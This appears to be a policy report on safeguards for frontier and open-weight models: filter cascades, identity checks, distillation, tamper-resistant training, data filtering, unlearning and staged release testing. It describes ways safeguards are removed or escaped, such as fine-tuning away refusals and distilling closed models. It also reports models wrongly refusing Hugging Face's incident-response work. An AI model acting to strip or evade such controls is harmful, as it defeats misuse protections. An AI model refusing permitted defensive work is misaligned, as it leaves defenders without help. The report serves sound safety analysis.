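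A more practical solution is to have a slower, more careful classifier check only the flagged requests. Suppose it keeps 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 90 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, so 47% would be right, but the system would miss five more harmful requests. The slower classifier would read only about 0.1% of the traffic. This estimate is optimistic, because the harmless requests that fooled the filter are likely to be harder to classify. If the second classifier clears only 90% of them, 1,000 wrong flags remain and about 8% of all flags are right.

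Both developers use this arrangement, though their first stage mostly detects topics rather than harm. Anthropic screens all Fable 5.1 traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. It then uses both results to decide whether to block. OpenAI's first stage is a fast topic classifier, and its second is a model trained to reason about which rule, if any, a response breaks.

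Identity data helps in a different way, by separating groups with different rates of abuse. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests come from new accounts with no verified owner, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. In that group, the original filter raises 57 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so 36% of its flags are correct. Among the other 9.9 million requests, it raises 38 correct flags and about 9,900 wrong ones, so 0.4% are correct. The developer could reasonably block flagged requests from the new accounts immediately and send flagged requests from other accounts for a second check.

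An account's history also helps distinguish attackers from ordinary users. If an ordinary user sends 20 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 900,000. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests would expect 19 flags if the filter catches 95% of them. But wrongful flags aren't independent for the people who most need an exception, since someone who analyses malware all day will set off the filter repeatedly.

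The average false-flag rate does not show this problem. If people defending computer systems send 20,000 of the day's requests and receive half of the 10,000 wrong flags, the filter wrongly stops a quarter of their requests, even though its overall false-flag rate is still 0.1%. Giving these users a less restrictive filter would remove up to half of the wrong flags, which is the best argument for trusted access, but it would also make their accounts more valuable to steal.

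### What weakens the controls

Hosted fine-tuning can weaken a closed model's refusals, and reselling access can weaken the controls around the model. When a company builds an application on a closed model, the model's developer may see the application's thousands of users as one large customer. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user to their requests. It can then restrict one abuser without cutting off the application's other users, but only if the company sends the identifiers.

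Cloud platforms add another party to access control. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore restricted the programme on Bedrock to customers with special arrangements for their data. A security firm approved to use the model on its own systems also needs separate approval before its staff can use it for a customer. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the less restricted model themselves, because that would give access to people it hasn't checked.

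Some businesses have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. Filters can still examine each request as it arrives, but the developer can't search past logs when it discovers a new kind of attack. Under these contracts, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped an agent. Monitoring is also less effective when nothing links separate requests into a conversation. Anthropic responded in June by requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It grants exemptions, and exempt organisations can use the verification programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form had earlier listed no-retention customers as ineligible.

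An identity check establishes who opened an account, not who is using it, so the schemes' questions cover passwords and devices as well as names. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys, and members will need sign-in methods that resist phishing. The two higher tiers also have seat limits, and an organisation that exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. These measures don't prevent an authorised employee from running a query for someone else.

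The last weakness is distillation, which lets someone escape the controls altogether. A company can send a closed model many prompts, collect the answers and train its own model on them. The copy won't match the original in everything, but it runs without the developer's identity checks or filters, and its owner can publish the weights. Shevlane's modification and reproduction controls are meant to prevent this, but keeping the weights secret isn't enough when customers can buy the answers and train on them.

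Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude, and Fable has a filter to detect them. When the filter detects one, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copier learns from a weaker model. Distillation is hard to detect because any single prompt may be an ordinary question about mathematics or code. The evidence is in the volume and pattern of requests, possibly across many accounts. The cyber and biology filters also limit what a copier can learn, since it can't train on answers the model never gave. The distillation filter mainly protects the general ability that makes a copy useful.

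### When the filter stops a defender

Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in shows how a wrongful block can hinder legitimate security work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that, to reconstruct the attack, staff needed to submit large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruders' control systems. Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused a large part of that work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

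The developers accept that such mistakes happen. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. The developers are responding by verifying more defenders rather than loosening the filters for everyone. Anthropic's expanded programme does this, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Defense Access now covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face was trying to do.

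Verification is a good but incomplete answer. Two days is a long time to wait for approval during a break-in, so a company has to enrol before it needs the access. Verified users still have to send sensitive evidence to someone else's servers. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure. It makes sense for an organisation that might have to investigate an attack to enrol early and also prepare its own model.

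David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a claim that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to, although this was one developer's account, not a controlled test. His argument is persuasive for tasks that an open-weight model does equally well, since an attacker can use that model instead. It is much weaker for tasks on which the closed model is still ahead, such as writing the kind of exploits Mythos 5.1 can produce. A developer could check every few months whether the best open-weight models can do the tasks its filters block, and relax the filters on tasks those models do equally well.

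Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because the controls work better when the developer knows more about its users. Individuals who want Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The 30-day retention rule applies to all non-exempt users of Anthropic's most capable models, including the great majority who will never send a harmful request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely linked. Anthropic says that it won't train models on the retained data, that it logs all human access and that it deletes nearly all of the data after 30 days. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

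CBS News reports that Anthropic's control of its closed system helped it discover people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. That is a strong reason to keep some records of risky traffic. It is less clear that a developer needs to keep everyone's conversations for a month, and this would be easier to judge if developers published how often they found abuse only by searching old logs.

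Who should decide which applicants get access remains an open question. Anthropic considers an applicant's line of work and customers, the laws it operates under and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible criteria for access to an exploit-writing tool, but they can exclude a competent security firm because of the country it is in.

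Government involvement doesn't necessarily solve this. The US government already takes part in reviews for Specialized Access, and in June it used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, days after their launch. Hugging Face could try Fable again by July. A defender relying on either model would have lost access during the suspension, however carefully Anthropic had verified them.

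## Building safeguards into weights before they are published

If a developer published the weights of Fable or Astra, the filters, identity checks and monitors around the model would not come with them. Only safeguards inside the weights are sure to reach every copy, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can only hope to make removing safeguards too burdensome for most people. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

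Researchers usually measure tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo such a safeguard, in training steps. In each step, the training software runs a small batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts the model's weights. Steps are a rough measure, since batches differ in size and someone equipped to run 100 steps can usually run 1,000. The cost of suitable data and expertise may matter more.

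### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

A model that never learned something has nothing to reveal when its refusals fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by filtering a model's training data. They first released the work in August 2025. As a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, they used fairly harmless biology that lies close to it. Their filter has two stages:

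1. A word list picks out suspicious documents. Another language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the stand-in topics. A training document with fewer than two listed terms passes without further checks, as about 92% did.
2. A small AI classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. It removes those above a set threshold and returns the others to the training data.

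The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens. For the main part of training, they used the word list alone and removed every document it caught, 8.42% of the total. They tried the classifier in a shorter final stage, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the stand-in topics. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

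To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the missing topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

That is a strong result by the standards of this field, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text in the original training run, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Data could be the larger expense. The stand-in dataset and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. But only one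 attacker has to pay for this, because others can then download the altered model.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, while preserving its useful abilities. Filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover only after a long training run that a filter failed, and then have to start again.

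### Training against a simulated attack

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that has already been trained, when it is too late to filter the training data. The best-known early method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. TAR simulates a short run of harmful fine-tuning, checks the result, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. It also trains the model on ordinary tasks to keep it useful, and repeats the cycle many times.

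Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe this family of methods with a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, is

*L*(θ) = *A*(θ) + λ*R*(θ′)

Here θ is the set of weights that the developer will publish, and θ′ is those weights after the simulated attack. *A* is low when the published model is safe and useful, *R* is low when the attack has failed, and λ sets how much *R* counts. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the total *L*. The weakness is that the developer has to choose a fixed length for the simulated attack that produces θ′, whereas a real attacker sees the published weights first and can then train for longer.

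TAR did poorly once other researchers tested it. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run. They cite earlier tests in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, but three try to make it break down under harmful training so that it becomes useless to the attacker. The researchers applied six of the fifteen to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then gave them all the same harmful training, which consisted of three passes through 9,000 examples.

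In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B under the most aggressive training, the six defended versions finished within 0.013 of an undefended one in harmfulness. A defence called VAA did keep one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some other models became harmful only as they lost general ability. These results probably overstate how well the defences work, since the researchers did not tailor the attack to any of them. But only one of the six, CTRAP, dates from 2026, so the newest methods may do better.

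*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models had extra defences, including TAR, and the researchers used the weights published by each defence's inventors. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, defended or not, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under the most damaging attack.

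### Claimed and tested durability

Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims about their defences with the results of outside tests. Developers often claim that new defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. In outside tests, the best methods lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many failed within dozens.

The gap is real, but mixed units may exaggerate it. Hossain and colleagues give the claimed figures in steps, whereas Casper and colleagues give them in examples, and one step usually uses several examples. With batches of 16, the size O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. A claim of 5,000 examples could therefore describe almost the same durability as a finding of 300 steps, but a claim of 5,000 steps would be about 17 times higher.

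The 10,000-step figure for data filtering also comes from the method's developers. Their attack was longer than any in the earlier studies they compared it with, which is reassuring, but outsiders should test the method too.

### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

Unlearning is meant to achieve the effect of filtering without retraining the model from scratch. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then trains it further to perform worse on the first set while preserving its performance on the second. Some methods push the model towards random answers on the unwanted topics. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it appears related to those topics.

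A model that fails a test after this treatment may have lost the knowledge or may have stopped using it. The speed at which the knowledge returns helps distinguish the two. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples could undo leading unlearning methods. Ten examples about something else can't teach a model virology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same pattern with circuit breaking, which quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

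In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied an unlearning method called MaxEnt to one model and filtered the training data of another, then fine-tuned both on the forbidden subjects. The unlearned model recovered almost to the level of a model trained on all the data, while the filtered model stayed well behind. They conclude that MaxEnt suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

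Some researchers have proposed teaching a model false information about hazardous procedures, so that anyone who removes its refusals gets wrong answers. Casper and colleagues note that such edits are hard to scale and can affect the model's other beliefs. They also wonder whether further training can fully remove some kinds of knowledge once a model has learned them.

### Withholding a separable part

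Filtering training data can make a model less useful to legitimate scientists. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a niche topic, so a model that is safe to publish may be of little use to a vaccine laboratory. A developer could train a second model for approved users, but would have to pay for another training run.

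Roland and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, developed a cheaper alternative called GRAM. Before training, for each hazardous subject, they add a small module to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology modules, but the software updates the general weights less often and sometimes freezes them, so most of what the model learns about virology is stored in the modules. During training on general text, the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. The developer can later delete the virology modules and publish the rest.

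GRAM was tested on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's modules removed the ability nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the ability was about as hard to restore. One training run produced a model that could be set up in 16 ways, with any combination of the four subjects present or absent, while filtering would need 16 runs. GRAM also did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which matters because real datasets are rarely well labelled.

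In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as models grew, compared with models of the same size trained on all the data. But larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subjects than smaller ones did. Anthropic cautions that nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale and that the experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do real tasks. It hasn't used the method in any Claude model, and researchers still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

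GRAM makes most sense for a developer that wants to publish a safe version and sell the full one to vetted customers through a hosted service. A developer with no such customers could simply filter the data. The withheld modules would need good security, since anyone who stole them could add them to the public copy.

### Keeping part of the model out of reach

Three other approaches give users part of a model without letting them run all of it freely. A developer could use them as steps towards a full release, though none produces an open-weight model in the usual sense.

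Split deployment puts some layers of the model on the user's machine and keeps the others on the developer's server. The user can't generate output without the server, so the developer can still refuse service. The two parts have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the private portion is small, though most of this research used small models. Nobody has established how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model grows or as the developer holds back more of it.

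Hardware locking ties the weights to certified chips that run only approved models. This requires specialised, secure hardware, which smaller companies may not be able to afford. Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful only in niche cases, if at all.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt users' inputs for it, so each request would still go through the developer. Current systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Tse and colleagues describe related schemes in which a model runs only after the chip receives an authorised key, and say that nobody has demonstrated these at frontier scale.

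All three also remove some of the benefits people want from open weights. For example, a hospital that must contact the developer for each request can't use the model offline, and it loses access if the developer shuts down.

### When a document supplies what the model lacks

A model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from scientific abstracts. They asked for questions that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with the right abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool might find such a document itself.

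Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, so unlearning can be a useful second layer. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied document when both were used at once.

This limit is serious, though the test may overstate it. The researchers designed the questions to be easy once the answer was on the page. In a real project, someone would have to find the right papers, notice which ones are wrong and fill in what they leave out. Human experts search their own field better than beginners, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Until there is one, a developer should assume that filtering slows down a user who has a search engine, but not that it stops them.

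### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, suggests that biology is a promising case for filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning. The company calls this a hypothesis because a capable enough model might still work out some of what the filter removed.

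Cyber attacks depend much more on general skill. A model that can analyze how a program works, find its errors and write code to test them can do much of what an attacker needs, and programmers pay for these same abilities. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. A model would still be good at programming if every document about hacking were removed from its training data, and removing enough code to prevent hacking would ruin it as a product.

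GRAM's success with cybersecurity does not necessarily contradict this. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text about the subject, and a model could become worse at that and still find flaws in software.

Filtering is also weak against harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. Their explanation is that almost any model is capable of rudeness, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents.

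### Choosing by type of hazard

Based on this evidence, a workable rule is for developers to filter harmful material out of the training data when a model can learn it only by reading it, and for everything else, to decide whether to publish the weights as if the safeguard weren't there.

| Type of hazard | What to build into the weights | What to assume once they are public |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge, such as work with dangerous pathogens | Filter the training data, with unlearning as a second layer | A well-funded group could restore the knowledge, and any user could supply documents |
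| Skill that useful work also needs, such as finding flaws in software | Refusal training, since no method has yet been shown to remove the skill and keep the usefulness | Every determined user has the full skill |
| Willingness to do something easy, such as writing abuse | Refusal training | Casual and accidental misuse falls, but altered copies will circulate |

Developers could add tamper-resistant training in any row if it doesn't make the model worse. It may delay an attacker, but the results from Zloczower and colleagues give a developer no good reason to publish a model that it would otherwise hold back. For dangerous cyber skills, the main choice is whether and when to release the weights.

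### Evidence for a durability claim

A developer may still believe that its safeguard is an exception. The failures above suggest what it should have to show:

- Results over time. The developer should plot harmfulness and general ability as the attack continues, then double its length and check that the result holds. A single score after a fixed number of steps says little about a longer attack.
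- An undefended version of the same model under the same attack. Without it, nobody can tell how much resistance comes from the safeguard.
- Several kinds of tampering, with settings tuned against this particular model and repeated runs. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the random starting point or the training software could overturn conclusions about TAR.
- General ability before and after the attack. A safeguard can look durable because it made the model worse to begin with, and an attack can look successful when it has left the model too damaged to help anyone.
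- Tests in which the model receives hazardous documents, both before and after tampering. For biology, the developer can use harmless stand-in material.
- The full cost of the attack, including data, expertise and computing. The developer should give both steps and examples, so that others can compare the figures.
- A test of the final weights by people who didn't design the safeguard and are free to choose their own attacks.

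A safeguard that passes testing has been shown to resist only the attacks that were tried. Tse and colleagues recommend using wider margins of uncertainty when estimating the remaining risk of an open-weight model than for one behind a controlled API, and accounting for that uncertainty in the release decision.

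## Testing and staging the release of weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to finish its testing before it publishes them. The decision has five steps:

1. Name the hazards. For each one, write down who might do the harm and which part of the job the model would do for them.
2. Estimate what a capable actor could get out of the weights after modifying them.
3. Compare that with what the same actor can already get from other models and tools.
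4. Choose a release channel, such as a hosted service, downloads for approved users or an open download.
5. Set the conditions for moving to a more open channel, including the results that would stop the move.

Developers have often released weights without testing altered versions of the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates show only how the model behaves before anyone has altered it.

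The developer also has to decide which attacker to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose data and computing power rival a developer's. It makes sense to test for the strongest group likely to share its altered model, because everyone else can download the model once it is shared. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models, so a reassuring result for a small model is weak evidence that a larger version is safe.

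### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

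OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to almost zero without damaging its general ability. The researchers then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking contests. OpenAI did not publish the modified weights.

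The comparison models were three open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3. In its biology tests, OpenAI ran o3 without its refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", which in biology is the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, took part in a further set of tests.

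| Test | Compared with | How the modified gpt-oss did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| The same tests | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | o3 | About level on average |
| The same tests | DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser | About 3 to 5 points better on average |
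| Professional-level hacking contests | o3 | Worse |
| Five simulated networks | o3 | Neither model succeeded without hints |

The modified model scored higher than human experts on one set of written biology questions but lower than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

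OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. It also reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave feedback on the study, but OpenAI designed the attack and made the decision itself.

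Some of the study's shortcuts probably exaggerate what gpt-oss added. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they compared their own model at its most dangerous with the others as released. Other shortcuts could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were basic, and the researchers did not train it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. The result is a good estimate of what one strong team could do in mid-2025, but a much weaker guide to what people might do with the same weights later.

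Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can improve an existing model. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. Few attackers have Z.ai's data and computing power, but GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and another well-equipped laboratory might have made similar progress with them. A brief attempt to train GLM-5.2 for hacking could have missed how much it could improve.

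In a comparable test described in July 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no more help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open-weight models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Together, these tests covered more hazards than the gpt-oss study, but the attack seems to have been milder, because the company describes removing the models' refusals but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. Its account gives conclusions without scores.

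### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

Both companies asked how much their model would add to what people could already do. This is called marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues draw on the discussion of it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024). If a new model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, publishing it adds little risk, however alarming its answers look on their own. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little to the lock-picking videos already online.

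An open-weight model should be compared with what an attacker can actually get. A closed model behind filters and identity checks is a poor baseline, because an open-weight model with the same score gives an attacker much more freedom. Even a score below that of o3 without its refusals doesn't prove that publishing gpt-oss gave attackers nothing new. Capability scores can also miss changes in convenience, so Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

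A more serious objection is that many small increases add up. Suppose a hazard test runs from 0 to 100, a score of 60 means that a model gives novices dangerous help, and the highest score among open-weight models is 40. If every developer releases only models that score at most 3 points above the highest score already available, that score can reach 61 after seven releases. Each developer could truthfully report that its own release added little, because each release raised the baseline for the next.

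If the starting score is *c* and each release may add up to *e* points, the best score after *n* releases can be as high as *c* + *ne*, and the rule doesn't limit *n*. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release.

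Supporters of marginal risk can reply that it is still the right way to make any single decision. If a model scoring 58 is already public, withholding one that scores 61 prevents only the harm added by those three points. Small increases may also give defenders time to adapt, so a score that was dangerous one year could be tolerable the next.

Both arguments are fair, but they don't justify using marginal risk as the only test. A developer can also set a fixed ceiling and refuse to publish any model above it, even when the marginal risk is small. In the example, the seventh developer would have to stop, and a three-point increase would matter if it took a model past the level at which it helps novices. The ceiling is much less effective once another developer has published a model above it, so it depends on all the leading open-weight developers keeping to it, either voluntarily or by law.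 Anyone who argues that defences have caught up should also have to show which defences have improved since the last release.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues, the one that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, combines these judgements into three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
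| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms both take precautions | Restricts or stages the release, for example by offering an API while it evaluates the weights, or giving access to vetted researchers |
| Red | The model has crossed a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

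If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, only measures by hosts, defenders and others in the ecosystem remain.

The framework calls for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed developer can reduce some of the risk with filters and account bans, whereas an open release gives every kind of attacker access at once and lets them train the model further. A closed model should therefore be evaluated in the form its customers will use, and an open-weight model by the most capability that anyone could extract from it. On the invented scale above, a closed model that scores 55 stays below the danger level of 60. If further training could add 8 points, the same model with open weights should count as 63. The developer should also leave a margin for capabilities that its own attack may have missed.

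Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society could withstand the harm, for example whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. They recommend a single judgement based on all these factors rather than a separate test for each. This approach is realistic, but outsiders would find the result hard to check because two careful people could put the same model in different zones.

The framework is weaker where it bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, giving a simplified evaluation to models well below them. Because closed models keep improving, an open-weight model that trails them by a year might still be far more capable than any previous open-weight model, and so carry a large marginal risk. It would be safer to compare each model with the best open-weight models and with a fixed ceiling.

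Three of the framework's eight named contributors work at Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in where the framework sets its boundaries. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. It states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but it cites Z.ai's own statement from 14 August, two weeks before the planned release. That statement can show what Z.ai intended, but not that it finished the evaluations.

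### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* adds that the model was available from the start through Z.ai's coding products and API. Tse and colleagues instead describe API access as coming after the partners' evaluation. The order matters because partners can't give defenders much of a head start if attackers get access the same day.

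Z.ai was cautious because, according to the model card, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. The card calls this capability "emergent", but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding software flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
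| ExploitBench, developing exploits (score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, exploitation tasks completed out of 869, longer time limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's published figures show how much an estimate of marginal risk can depend on the choice of test. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored 80.0 on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3 looks only slightly better at finding flaws. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks, little more than half as many as GLM-5.3. A developer that reported only its CyberGym score could call its model's marginal risk small.

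The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, though noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the date as 25 August. The licence is close to the short, permissive MIT licence, apart from one condition. Companies that sell others the use or fine-tuning of the model, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition exempts products that build the model into particular features and brokers that only relay requests to another host.

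This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which could reach the most customers with the model. But smaller hosts can offer it without a review, and a criminal running a private copy has no reason to follow the licence. The condition also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai published under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model.

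Cornelißen argues that hardware requirements limit the danger of the full model. Its weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed version needs 217. He adds that anyone who can afford a machine to run it could already have bought access to a commercial model for $20. This underestimates what the attacker gains because, as he also says, no supplier can block a self-hosted model. An attacker could also rent the hardware for a few hours or use a smaller model such as Flash.

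### What two weeks could establish

During the two-week delay, Z.ai could have run standard tests, removed the model's refusals to see what remained, let partners look for weaknesses, and warned the maintainers of important software about the worst flaws the model had found. If the company did any of this, it published little about the results. The model card gives cyber scores and describes how Z.ai obtained them, but it reports no tests of refusals or of a modified model. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

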